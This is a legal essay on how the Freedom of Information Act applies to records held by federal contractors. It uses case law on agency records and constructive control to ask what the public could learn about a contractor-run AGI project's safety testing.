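# Public access to records that government contractors hold, and what it means for a contractor-run AGI project

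## How a public records request works and what contractors do for the government

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any person the right to request records from United States federal agencies. Congress passed it in 1966, and it is now section 552 of title 5 of the United States Code. A requester does not have to be a citizen or give a reason. To withhold a record, an agency must rely on one of the law's nine exemptions.

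The right to request records applies to agencies, but agencies do much of their work through outside organizations. Universities carry out federally funded research, companies build weapons and write software, and contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. These organizations often keep the files on their own servers, and whether the public can get them is sometimes a difficult legal question. The same rules would apply if the government hired a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. How much outsiders could learn about the project would depend on who held its records, the terms of the contract, and who asked.

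### From request to lawsuit

A reporter who wants the safety test reports for a computing system that a company operates for the Department of Energy would write to the department, not the company. The act, as published on the government's govinfo site, requires the request to describe the records reasonably and follow the agency's published rules on procedure and fees. *Procedural Requirements*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to the act, says a description is adequate if agency staff can tell which records the requester wants and find them. A request for the reports on last March's tests would probably meet that standard. Asking whether the system is safe would not be a valid request, because agencies have no duty to answer questions, do research or create documents that do not exist.

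The department then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply. It can take ten more in "unusual circumstances", which include needing to collect records from field facilities away from the office handling the request. Most contractor-run sites fit that description. The deadline covers only the decision, and the department only has to provide the documents "promptly" after that.

Staff next search the agency's records, making reasonable efforts to search electronically, and read what they find. Sometimes they consult other agencies with an interest in the material. They may withhold a passage only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. They must release the rest of the record if they can reasonably separate it from the exempt passages, and they normally mark on the released pages how much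 they cut and under which exemption.

A reporter who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to answer. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), part of the National Archives, can also mediate and give advisory opinions, but it cannot order an agency to release anything. OGIS handled 6,061 cases in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September (OGIS, 2026).

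The reporter may sue for the records in federal district court after losing the appeal, or without appealing if the agency has missed its deadline. The judge decides the matter afresh, without deferring to the agency, and may read the disputed documents in private. The judge can also make the government pay the legal fees of a requester who substantially prevails.

In court, the agency, not the requester, must prove that an exemption applies. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2* quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *DOJ v. Tax Analysts* (1989), which also requires the agency to prove that disputed material is not an agency record. This should help anyone seeking a contractor's files, since the requester has usually seen neither the files nor how the agency uses them.

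In practice it helps less than one might hope. Judges settle nearly all FOIA cases on written submissions, without a trial, and the agency's submissions are mainly sworn declarations by its own officials. The agency often adds a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the exemption claimed for it. Courts presume that detailed declarations are made in good faith, and a requester's speculation does not overcome that presumption. Courts also give considerable weight to officials' predictions of harm to national security. So a reporter who suspects that the Energy Department really controls the company's test reports needs some evidence of it, and the department and the company hold most of that evidence.

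### How long it takes

Public records requests often take longer than the law allows. Agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, a record and 13.7% more than the year before, and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The backlog of requests past the legal time limit rose 27% to 339,671. Simple requests took 48.96 days on average, up from 23 in fiscal year 2015. Complex requests involve a lot of material or several offices. A quarter of those that agencies finished took more than 100 days, and about one in 43 took more than 400.

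Appeals are even slower relative to their deadline. They averaged 93.76 days across the government and 195.37 days at the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The appeals backlog more than doubled in a year, to 11,652.

Someone asking about a contractor's technical work would probably fare worse than even these averages suggest. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, many of them from people who want immigration files. Two exemptions that protect personal privacy made up 61% of the exemptions agencies cited, while those for classified information and for trade secrets and other confidential business information together made up less than 1%. The typical request, then, is for a file about a person. The reporter's request for test reports would need a search at a distant site and very likely a consultation with the company, and it would almost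 certainly go into the complex queue.

Meanwhile, the government's FOIA staff fell from the equivalent of 5,628 full-time employees in fiscal year 2024 to 4,823 a year later. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reported a 16% fall across the 15 Cabinet departments and ten large independent agencies, and noted that many of those who left were experienced. Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, counted more than 600 information specialists who had resigned or lost their jobs since the start of the second Trump administration, and described bounced emails and broken request portals.

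Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (September 2026) that many reporters have stopped using FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. His worst example was the Department of Education, which took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. In August 2025, as part of an effort to clear out old requests in bulk, the Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, told everyone whose request dated from before October 2024 to confirm by email that they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

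### Three questions in every dispute

Apart from delay, the outcome of a request depends on three questions, whose order matters: whether the body that received the request is an agency, whether the document is an agency record, and whether an exemption applies. These questions follow from the wording of the act. The Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980) that a court has power under FOIA only where an agency has "improperly" "withheld" "agency records", according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 1*.

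For public records requests, an agency is an executive or military department, a government corporation or government-controlled corporation, an independent regulatory agency, or another establishment in the executive branch. Congress, the courts and ordinary private companies are not agencies. Whether a body is an agency is usually undisputed, but a dispute can delay a case for a long time. The current example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025. A watchdog group sued for its records, as Viviani (2026) reported in *Fight over Elon Musk's DOGE records heads to Supreme Court*. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to take the case. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the justices will review a ruling that allowed the group limited discovery, meaning compulsory disclosure of evidence, to find out whether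 DOGE is an agency. After more than a year and a half, the parties were still arguing over how to settle that question.

A document is an agency record if an agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. The exemptions for classified information, business secrets, personal privacy and so on apply only to documents that pass this test.

A reporter loses much more by failing at the second question, whether the document is an agency record, than at the third, whether an exemption applies. If the company's test report is an agency record with one secret paragraph, the department normally has to release the rest. But it doesn't have to release any of a report that isn't an agency record, and it can withhold the report without claiming an exemption or identifying a harm.

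In fiscal year 2025, agencies closed 1.48% of the requests they processed, or about 24,000, on the ground that the material was not an agency record, the Department of Justice found. The number of people who ran into this obstacle is probably higher. Agencies closed another 29.73%, or about 486,000 requests, because they found no records, and an official who searches the agency's own files for something that only a contractor holds may well report finding none.

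### How outsiders do public work

Whether a document ever reaches an agency depends a good deal on how the government engaged the people who wrote it.

A grant is money that an agency gives, typically to a university or nonprofit, for work that serves a public purpose and that the agency doesn't closely direct. The agency receives progress and financial reports, while the researchers usually keep the raw data, notebooks and correspondence. In an ordinary procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use under detailed purchasing rules, and the contract lists what the company must deliver. The list rarely includes drafts, internal email or personnel files, so the company keeps them.

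Under a management and operating contract, a company or university runs a government-owned site, such as a national laboratory, for the government. The contractor's employees write most of the site's records, from experiment logs to safety reports, and keep most of them there. The contract therefore specifies which records belong to the government and which belong to the contractor. The government owns its share even though the contractor made and keeps those records. The contractor's share commonly includes personnel files and internal business papers.

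Some agencies, including the Department of War and NASA, can also buy research or prototypes through an "other transaction," an agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules. The usual clauses on data and records do not apply automatically, so the two sides negotiate them. A company with something the government badly wants may be able to keep its source code, design data and detailed test results, and hand over only the prototype and a report.

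A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, joins a federal laboratory with an outside partner. Both can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner can contribute money. The partner generally keeps the data it brought and the working papers from its share of the research. The laboratory keeps the rest, so if a contractor runs the laboratory, those records are privately held too.

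These are only tendencies. An agency can write a grant that requires the raw data, or an other transaction agreement that requires every test log. So the government can end up with very different files from two projects that do the same work.

### The public, the auditors and Congress

A contractor's records can be sought by FOIA requesters, by inspectors general, who audit and investigate inside federal agencies, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, and by congressional committees. Each group's claim to see the records has a separate legal basis, and one group's right does not extend to the others.

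A clause that lets government auditors inspect a company's books does not give the public a right to read them. In *Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine v. USDA* (2018), which the Department of Justice guide summarizes, the Agriculture Department had authority to audit the records of another party to the suit. The requesters wanted the department to conduct an audit and give them the results. The court refused to order this, reasoning that it would in effect compel the agency to create an agency record.

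FOIA states that it is "not authority to withhold information from Congress", so an agency cannot refuse a committee's request solely because an exemption would let it refuse a reporter's. Individual members of Congress who write on their own have only the same FOIA rights as anyone else, although the executive branch's policy is to give them more where it can.

Congress's interest in a document does not make it public, and sometimes keeps it from the public. Papers over which Congress has clearly kept control are not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, even when they are in an agency's files. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the National Security Agency's refusal to release an almost sixty-year-old report on the 1967 attack on the USS Liberty, a Navy intelligence ship. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* reported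 that the court did so because Congress had kept the report outside the act.

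## Why the contractor cannot be asked directly, and when an agency has obtained its files

FOIA binds only agencies, and ordinary contractors don't meet the standard courts apply for treating a company as one. A reporter who wants a contractor's test reports has a better chance by showing that the Department of Energy created or obtained them. Since 1980, it has not been enough to show that the department could have obtained them but chose not to.

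### When a company counts as an agency

A "Government controlled corporation" is the closest thing to a contractor with private shareholders on FOIA's list of agencies, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552*. When Congress expanded FOIA's definition of an agency in 1974, the committee that settled the final text wrote that it did not mean to include companies that receive federal money but are neither chartered nor controlled by the government.

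The courts took their standard for how much government control makes an organization a federal agency from an accident case, *United States v. Orleans* (1976). A local anti-poverty group with federal funding had organized an outing, and the people in charge were accused of negligence. The United States would be liable only if the group was a federal agency. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it was not, because the government did not supervise its daily operations.

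Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to public records in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). The Court wrote that federal money does not turn a private body's acts into the government's acts without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". Checking that the recipient keeps to the terms of its funding does not count as such supervision.

Lower courts have applied the standard to FOIA ever since, though it may not suit this new use. A person could sensibly want a strict rule for deciding whether taxpayers pay for somebody else's carelessness in an accident case, and a looser one for deciding whether the public can read files about work that taxpayers have already paid for.

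One of them, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applied it to a national laboratory in *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998). John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted CLERVER, a video conferencing program that let people in different places work on the same technical drawing. Sandia Corporation had developed it while running Sandia National Laboratories for the Energy Department. Gilmore planned to put the program on the internet. He argued, among other things, that a laboratory like Sandia was an agency.

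This argument had some support. Sandia's directors and senior staff had to be acceptable to the department. Lockheed Martin, which by then owned the company, could not transfer control of it without permission. When the contract ended, the department could buy all of Sandia's shares, make the board resign and pass the company to a new contractor. Some people had even complained that the department micromanaged the laboratories.

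Judge Orrick still found that Sandia was not an agency. Sandia's own managers ran the laboratory day to day, and its employees received no federal salaries or benefits. The department had not chosen any of the current directors, and no department employees sat on the board. The department's right to buy the shares showed only that it could change contractors. Orrick considered its regular performance reviews a prudent check on a contract that did not amount to control.

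Orrick also compared Sandia with bodies that other courts had ruled on. Courts had held that the Red Cross, the Smithsonian and Amtrak were not government-controlled corporations, even though the government could appoint eight of the Red Cross's fifty governors. An appeals court held in 1976 that Freddie Mac, the mortgage company, was one. At the time, Freddie Mac had a federal charter, a presidentially appointed board, and staff who were officers and employees of the United States, and it was expressly designated as an agency. A company that signs a contract with the government has none of these features.

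In *Missouri ex rel. Garstang v. United States Dep't of Interior* (2002), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result on facts that look much better for the requester. Seven states had formed a nonprofit committee to protect the natural resources of the Missouri River, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service lent it a full-time coordinator, Mike LeValley. Congress's appropriations paid his salary, and he wrote and kept the committee's records in his office at a federal wildlife refuge in Iowa. Missouri asked for the files because it feared that the committee was pushing for river policy that would hurt the state.

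It lost. The committee's chair directed LeValley's daily work, while the Service handled his leave, time sheets and annual review. The records sat in a separate filing system that no other Service employee had worked on or opened. So the committee was not an agency, and its records did not become the Service's just because a federal employee kept them on federal property. The judges did say that one document, a recommendation the Service had used when writing to the Army Corps of Engineers about river policy, was an agency record. The Service had also handed over some committee papers from its own files.

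Courts have not relaxed the standard since. In *Gardner v. DOE* (2024), a federal judge in New Mexico dismissed a FOIA claim against a private company over a letter about a security clearance. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the judge held that a federal contractor's association with the government does not by itself make it subject to the act.

A requester does have one argument from the wording of another law. The federal information policy rules in Title 44 of the U.S. Code define "agency" in almost the same words as FOIA, but they exclude government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including defense laboratories. FOIA has no such exclusion, which suggests that Congress knew how to write one and didn't. I don't expect this argument to help a requester much, because at most it shows that a contractor-run laboratory could be an agency if the government supervised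 it closely enough, and *Gilmore* found that the Energy Department did not.

### If the government bought most of an AI company

Suppose the government bought 60% of the shares in an AI company and left its managers, staff and directors in place. Could the public send FOIA requests to the company?

The requester would probably lose on control. The managers would still make the daily decisions, and the employees would still work for the company. The government could replace the board, but the Energy Department had a comparable power over Sandia once the contract ended, and Judge Orrick gave it little weight. The requester could answer that a majority shareholder has more control than a customer with an option to buy, because it can vote out the directors whenever the company's rules allow. That difference is real, but it is less clear whether it matters under a test based on who supervises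 the work each day.

The requester's better argument is about ownership. FOIA also covers any "Government corporation", which section 103 of title 5 of the U.S. Code defines as a corporation "owned or controlled" by the United States. FOIA is also in title 5, so the definition should apply to it. If ownership is enough, the requester doesn't have to prove daily supervision. The company would reply that "owned" means wholly owned, and that a business with 40% of its shares in private hands is not government-owned. *Gilmore* doesn't help either side, because private companies had always owned all of Sandia and Orrick had no reason to consider what partial government ownership would mean.

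I suspect a court would leave the company outside FOIA as long as the government actually stayed out of running it, but the ownership argument is good enough that nobody should be confident of that. If federal officials began to approve each training run or choose the senior staff, the requester would also have a much stronger argument that the government controls the company. Congress could settle the matter when it paid for the shares. It did so for Amtrak, whose governing statute applies FOIA to the railroad in any fiscal year in which it receives a federal subsidy.

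If the company became an agency, the public could request any of its records, from emails to test logs, and the company would have to produce them or cite an exemption. Otherwise, access would still depend on which of the company's records a government department had obtained.

### The diabetes study

The leading case on what it means for an agency to obtain a document is *Forsham*, which arose from a dispute among doctors. In 1959 a group of physicians and scientists formed the University Group Diabetes Program to compare five diabetes treatments. They followed more than 1,000 patients at 12 clinics for five to eight years and produced more than 55 million records. Federal grants of about $15 million paid for the entire study.

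In 1970 the group reported that patients who took tolbutamide, a common diabetes drug, were more likely to die of heart disease than patients on the other treatments. It later reported a similar problem with another drug, phenformin. Many specialists disagreed. An association of physicians who treated diabetes asked the group for its raw data to check the findings, and the group refused. The physicians then asked for the data from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose institute for diabetes research had awarded the grants.

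The government had strong links to the data. The grant rules let the institute inspect the records whenever it needed to check compliance, and take permanent custody of them by asking, but it never did either. It hired an outside body, the Biometric Society, to assess the study, and the society looked at some of the raw data but passed none of it on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the study when it proposed warning labels for the drugs, and the department cited the study when it suspended phenformin in 1977.

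The physicians lost seven to two. Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion argues in several steps, some stronger than others.

Rehnquist began with the word "agency". Congress gave the public a right to agency records, and it left private grant recipients out of the definition of an agency even though the government funds and supervises them. He reasoned that it would be odd if the same funding and supervision turned all the recipients' papers into agency records, because the public would then get indirectly the access that Congress had refused to give directly.

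This shows that money and oversight are not enough, but it doesn't show what would be. Rehnquist accepted that a private body's records could become an agency's records in some circumstances, so he also needed the premise that a document can be an agency record only if an agency has created or obtained it. FOIA doesn't say this, but Rehnquist found support in two other laws, on the disposal of government records and on presidential papers, which apply to documents that the government has made, created or received.

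Rehnquist put more weight on FOIA's exemption for business secrets. It protects confidential information "obtained from a person", and no exemption protects secrets that a company has kept to itself. He argued that Congress probably never expected FOIA to reach those secrets, since it could hardly have thought they deserved less protection than secrets an agency had obtained.

Finally, the Court decided that having a right to obtain the data is not the same as obtaining it. An agency has no duty to create records for a requester, and Rehnquist thought that ordering one to collect the data would amount to making it create records. He also worried that the physicians' argument would cover too many private papers, since the government has a legal right to inspect an enormous number of them, including taxpayers' accounts and employers' safety records. Even a rule limited to rights under grants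 and contracts would reach widely, because the diabetes institute alone had about 18,000 research grants outstanding.

The FDA's reliance on the study therefore made no difference. The FDA had relied on published reports, and relying on a report does not make the underlying data an agency record if no agency has created or obtained the data.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought this missed the point of the act. The FDA's conclusions could be no stronger than the data behind them, so nobody could judge the agency's decision without seeing the data. Brennan would have asked how important a record is for understanding what the government did and how closely the government was tied to it, including who prompted, paid for and supervised the work and who still had power over the results. The physicians had alleged that the National Institutes of Health started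 the study and took responsibility for its research plan, and the group kept the data only as long as the government let it.

Brennan also responded to the majority's evidence. He argued that a law on the disposal of government records naturally covers only what the government holds, because an agency can't throw away a document it never had. As for the exemption for business secrets, he could not imagine a company producing secrets with public money or for public purposes without ever submitting them, so Congress had no reason to write an exemption for unsubmitted secrets.

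I find Brennan more convincing on the statute's wording, which doesn't address the question, and the majority more convincing on the practical consequences. Under Brennan's test, an agency would have to weigh its ties to every set of outside data it relied on, and many grant recipients would not know whether their notebooks were open to the public until a judge ruled. Brennan admitted that his test drew no bright line. But he also saw the drawback of the majority's rule, which is that an agency can pay for research, act on its conclusions and keep the evidence from the public by never asking for it.

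The decision concerned a grant, and Rehnquist stressed that Congress treats grants differently from procurement contracts. In a footnote, Brennan took this to mean that the Court might decide differently if an agency had bought the data under a procurement contract. The majority did not rule on documents that an agency has a duty to obtain, and declined to define what an agency must do to obtain a document.

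### Files that leave the building, and files that never arrive

On the day it decided *Forsham*, the U.S. Supreme Court also decided *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), which concerned documents that were created inside the government and later removed. Henry Kissinger's secretaries listened in on most of his telephone calls and typed up summaries, and sometimes full transcripts. In October 1976, while he was still secretary of state, he had these notes moved from the State Department to Nelson Rockefeller's estate in New York. That December he gave them to the Library of Congress, which is not an agency, on terms that kept them closed to the public for years.

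Two groups of requesters asked the State Department for the notes after Kissinger had taken them. The Court ruled against the requesters, even assuming that the notes were agency records and that Kissinger had broken the law by taking them. An agency cannot withhold something it neither possesses nor controls, and FOIA does not require it to sue to get a document back. Federal records laws leave the decision whether to sue to officials and the attorney general.

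William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist, had asked for notes earlier, when they were still in Kissinger's office at the State Department, but he also lost. The notes dated from Kissinger's time as a White House adviser, and FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff. The department had not produced, filed or used them. The Court remarked that if being in Kissinger's office were enough to make the notes agency records, the books on his shelves would have been agency records too.

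The rulings on Kissinger's notes mean that the timing of a request for a contractor's files matters a great deal. If the Energy Department receives a test report in March and sends its only copy back to the company in April, a request in May may well come too late. The requester would have to show that the department still controlled the company's copy. This is sometimes possible, but it requires evidence about the contract and how officials use the document. The Court did not decide what should happen if an official deliberately sent a document out of the agency to get around a FOIA request.

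The Ninth Circuit's *Rojas v. FAA* (2021) shows how these rules work when an agency hires a consultant. In 2015 Jorge Rojas applied to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to be an air traffic controller. The application included a computerized test of traits such as self-confidence and teamwork. The FAA rejected him because of his answers and told him that outside experts had independently validated the test.

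Rojas asked to see the evidence. A consulting firm, APTMetrics, had developed and validated the test. In court, Rojas challenged the part of the FAA's search that the agency's own lawyers had done. The lawyers had found three documents that the firm had sent them about that work, and the FAA withheld all three. Rojas argued that the agency should also have searched the firm's files, where the validation studies and the data behind them were sure to be.

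Eleven judges heard the case. The majority had just held that a consultant's papers can count as internal to the agency when the agency wants to withhold them, and it admitted that it seemed counterintuitive to treat the same consultant as an outsider when a requester wants a search. But it considered itself bound by Supreme Court precedent. The FAA did not possess the firm's files, and it made no difference that the agency could have asked for them. Several judges who dissented on other points agreed with the majority on this one.

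Rojas did win on whether the FAA had adequately searched its own files. The agency's only evidence about its search was a declaration that the lawyers who had advised on the hiring process were asked to review their records. The court found this too vague and sent the case back. So a requester who can't force a search of the contractor's files can still insist on a proper search of the agency's, which in a case like this one might turn up an email with a study attached.

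The result is still troubling because the FAA told a rejected applicant that experts had validated its test, yet the applicant had no right to make the agency look for the validation studies in the one place they were certain to be. This can happen even when an agency isn't hiding anything. A busy official asks for a short summary because that is all anyone has time to read, and the full study stays with the firm.

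### What Congress changed

Congress has softened these rules twice, each time for a narrow class of records.

In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama had a provision added to a large spending bill after Harvard researchers declined to release the data behind a study that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set air pollution standards. The Shelby Amendment required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change its rules on grants so that the public could obtain data from federally funded research through FOIA. When someone requests data that the rules cover, the agency must ask the researchers for it and may charge the requester for the cost. The researchers must provide the data within a reasonable time. An agency can therefore no longer defeat a request for such data by never having collected it.

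OMB's 1999 rules applied only to grants to universities, hospitals and other nonprofits, and covered only the data behind published findings that the government had used in developing an action with the force of law, such as a regulation. They excluded drafts, plans for future research, peer reviews, trade secrets and private medical information.

The physicians in *Forsham* might have got much of what they wanted under these rules if the FDA had made its warning labels compulsory based on the study, but they would have got nothing if it had only advised doctors to be careful. The rules would not have helped Rojas, because APTMetrics was working for the FAA as a consultant, not on a research grant.

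The other change came in the OPEN Government Act of 2007, which expanded FOIA's definition of a record to include information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". An agency that stores its old case files in a company's warehouse, or its email on a company's servers, can't refuse a request for them just because the company holds them.

This clause applies only to information that would be an agency record if the agency kept it, and that the contractor keeps in order to manage records for the agency. It covers a company that stores the Energy Department's archive, but not one that tests a computing system and keeps the results because its engineers need them, even if the department paid for every test. The *Rojas* majority did not mention the clause when it explained why the FAA had no duty to search APTMetrics' files.

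Some cases will fall in between. A contract might require the company to run a database of test results that is both its engineers' working tool and the department's official record of the tests. A requester could argue that the company maintains the database for the department at least partly for records management, and the clause does not specify whether that has to be the only purpose. To avoid the argument, the department could state the database's purpose in the contract.

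### A dashboard that nobody saves

These rules developed around paper records, when it was usually obvious whether an agency had a copy. It is much less obvious whether an agency has obtained a contractor's information when officials view it on a screen.

Suppose the company running the computing system gives the Energy Department a login to a live dashboard of safety tests. Every morning an official opens it, reads the failure rates and decides whether the work can continue. Nobody prints the page or saves a file. A reporter then asks the department for the dashboard's figures for March 3.

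The department would say that it never obtained the records. *Forsham* refers to records that pass from private to agency control, and none seem to have done so here. When the FDA audited the diabetes study, it examined and copied a small sample of the raw data. A judge in the phenformin proceedings later ordered the FDA to produce all the study data in its possession, and the agency handed over what it had copied, abstracted or moved to government premises. That order was not a FOIA ruling, so it proves little by itself, but it fits the ordinary idea that you possess what you took away, not everything you looked at.

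The reporter can reasonably reply that the department uses its right of access every day and bases decisions on what it sees, whereas the diabetes institute never used its right to see the data. The *Forsham* majority said only that an unused right of access is not enough, and expressly left open what else an agency would have to do. In the Missouri River case, the Eighth Circuit noted that no Service employee apart from the coordinator had opened the committee's files, which suggests that opening them could matter. Also, to show the page, the company's server has to send the figures to a government computer, which holds them for at least a moment, so on a literal view the department receives a copy every morning.

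I think the reporter would probably still lose, mainly because of timing. FOIA covers only records that an agency controls when the request arrives, and under *Kissinger* it doesn't require the agency to keep anything before then. Even if the department did obtain the figures on March 3, its temporary copy is gone. Only the company's copy remains, if the dashboard stores past figures at all, and in the Ninth Circuit *Rojas* is an obstacle to requesting documents that only a contractor possesses. The reporter would need to persuade a court that the department controls the company's copy, and the best evidence would be the official's daily use of it.

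It might matter why nobody saved the page. If officials had no need to, the reporter has little to complain about under FOIA. If their lawyers had told them to view the results but never download them, so that the public couldn't request them, the case would resemble one the Court left undecided in *Kissinger*, in which an official sends a document away to get around a request. The cases would differ somewhat, because the figures would never have been in the department's files. A judge who disliked the arrangement would have some room to say so, but no clear authority to order the company's figures released.

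In practice the reporter should ask for records the department made from the figures, such as a note that the failure rate doubled overnight, an email telling the company to stop work, or a screenshot, if anybody took one. Because the department created these documents, the reporter could get them without proving anything about the dashboard, subject to the exemptions. They might show what worried the official on March 3, but not the test results the official chose not to write down.

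## When an agency controls a document it does not hold

An agency can control a document that exists only in a contractor's files. Courts call this constructive control, and when they find it, the public can request the document as if the agency had its own copy. Courts have found constructive control in only a handful of cases, and in most of these, officials had closely directed the contractor's work, used the results, or both.

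### Two requirements and four factors

*Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) concerned copies of court decisions that the department kept in its tax files. The Supreme Court held that, for a document to be an agency record, an agency must have created or obtained it and must control it at the time of the request. The Court used "control" to mean that the materials "have come into the agency's possession" in the course of its official duties, according to the Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor*.

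Taken literally, that would rule out almost every document that only a contractor holds. But the Justice Department already had the tax decisions, so the Court did not need to consider what happens when somebody else has the only copy. Lower courts have had to decide that question, and they disagree.

The most influential test of whether an agency controls a document comes from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. FOIA lets any requester sue in Washington, so a reporter in Colorado can choose to have this court's precedents apply. The test has four factors: whether the document's creator meant to keep or give up control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files.

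Judges weigh these factors together, so a requester can win without winning on all four. A Justice Department manual quoted in Sekera (2017) calls control "the predominant consideration" for contractors' records. In a 2014 case about records at the National Archives, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had first quoted the test from a vacated opinion, and called the test an uncertain guide to records from bodies outside FOIA. Judges still use it because they have no better test.

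The evidence is often mundane. In *Reich v. DOE* (2011), which the Department of Justice's *Agency Records* summarizes, a private company had written a draft and a final version of an investigative report. A company vice president emailed the draft to an official at the Energy Department, and the judge inferred that the official was meant to keep it. But the vice president took back every copy of the final version at the end of each meeting, including a binder the official had received a few days earlier, which suggested that the company wanted to keep control of that version.

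Both versions had a front-page notice prohibiting the department from disclosing them, so the judge found that the department had little freedom to use them. One employee had skimmed the draft and nobody had relied on either version, which the judge considered arguably the most important factor. The draft was still in the department's email archive, but storage alone did not make it part of the department's records. So neither version was an agency record, even though the department had obtained both.

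A front-page notice won't always be such strong evidence of control. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington considered emails from House committee staff with a standard footer claiming control of everything the staff sent to federal agencies. The judge found that a footer staff could paste into any email did not show that Congress clearly meant to keep control, according to the Department of Justice's *Am. Oversight, Inc. v. HHS* (2025). A requester could make a similar argument about a contractor that stamps "confidential" on every page it produces, although courts may be less suspicious of a company that wants to protect its own papers.

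### The smoking tapes

The leading case on constructive control is the D.C. Circuit's *Burka v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (1996). Between December 1991 and August 1992, Robert Burka filed several requests for information about smoking and cigarette advertising, eventually focusing on data from a large federal experiment.

The National Cancer Institute, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, ran the $45 million experiment from 1986 to 1993. Researchers paired similar communities in eleven parts of the United States and Canada. In each pair they chose one community at random for four years of anti-smoking campaigns in schools, workplaces, clinics and the media, and used the other for comparison. Before the campaigns began, they surveyed adults by telephone in 1988 and gave about 8,000 ninth-graders a long written questionnaire in 1990.

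The institute hired Information Management Systems (IMS) to coordinate the collection and analysis of the data. Two other firms conducted the telephone survey and gave IMS the results on computer tapes. IMS also copied the ninth-graders' answers onto tape. It kept all the tapes and sent the paper questionnaires to the National Institutes of Health, which stored them in a federal records center.

The government had the ninth-graders' answers on paper, and a contractor had the same answers on tape. The department conceded that the questionnaires were agency records but denied that the tapes were, because they were not on its property and its employees had not created them.

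The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It accepted that federal funding alone would not have been enough under *Forsham*. But the department had exercised "extensive supervision and control" over how the firms collected and analyzed the data, and the court concluded that the firms had acted on the department's behalf when they made the tapes. On this view, an agency can create a document through a contractor much as it does through its own staff.

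The court then found that the department had constructive control of the tapes. The institute had ordered them and planned to take physical possession of them when the project ended. It had said it would release the data after its researchers published their articles, and had forbidden IMS to release anything before then. Its staff had also read the data and relied heavily on it in those articles and in developing policy.

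The court seems to have based its ruling on the fact that the institute treated the data as its own, even deciding when the public could see it. The court did not mention any evidence that the tapes had become part of the institute's filing system.

*Burka* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court dealt with constructive control in about a paragraph, mostly by endorsing the trial judge's analysis, and did not describe what the supervision consisted of. In a footnote, it said it was unclear whether the department still disputed constructive control on appeal. Most of the opinion addresses the department's argument that an exemption let it withhold the data until its researchers had published in good journals. The court rejected that argument and sent the case back.

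### An audit and 260 chimpanzees

The next case began with flawed data in a breast cancer study. The National Cancer Institute had concluded from the study in the early 1990s that removing a breast tumor and the tissue around it was as effective as removing the whole breast. Then investigators found that Roger Poisson, a Montreal doctor with 354 patients in the study, had included patients who did not qualify. The institute reanalyzed the data and announced in March 1994 that the conclusion still held. A few days later the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the reanalysis was flawed too.

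The institute commissioned an audit the next month and eventually gave the work to EMMES Corporation in Maryland. John Crewdson, a *Tribune* reporter, requested the audit records, and the institute said it had to produce only those it possessed. Rebecca Pallmeyer, then a magistrate judge in Chicago, ruled for the newspaper in February 1997. She wrote that an agency can't avoid FOIA by delegating a sensitive assignment to a contractor when the agency itself effectively creates and controls the records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal agency must turn over records held by auditor* (1997).

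The institute's instructions were the best evidence of control, because they left EMMES little freedom to decide what question to answer. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Private contractor must release study data* (1999), the institute had told EMMES to precisely validate the earlier statistics and to "verify precisely" that the results had not changed.

After Crewdson won, the institute retrieved and released some of the records but refused to produce the rest, and the *Tribune* went back to court to enforce its judgment of March 31, 1997, according to *Chicago Tribune Company v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (1998), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. EMMES argued that neither FOIA nor the ruling applied to it. In May 1999, more than four years after Crewdson's first request, the court held that EMMES had to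 comply.

The third case people usually cite for constructive control is *In Defense of Animals v. National Institutes of Health* (2008), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. An animal protection group wanted information about roughly 260 chimpanzees (Animal Legal & Historical Center, *Great Apes*). The government owned the animals and a contractor looked after them. According to Hammitt's *Case Hopes to Expand What is Available under FOIA* (2013), the court held that the records of the chimpanzees' care were agency records.

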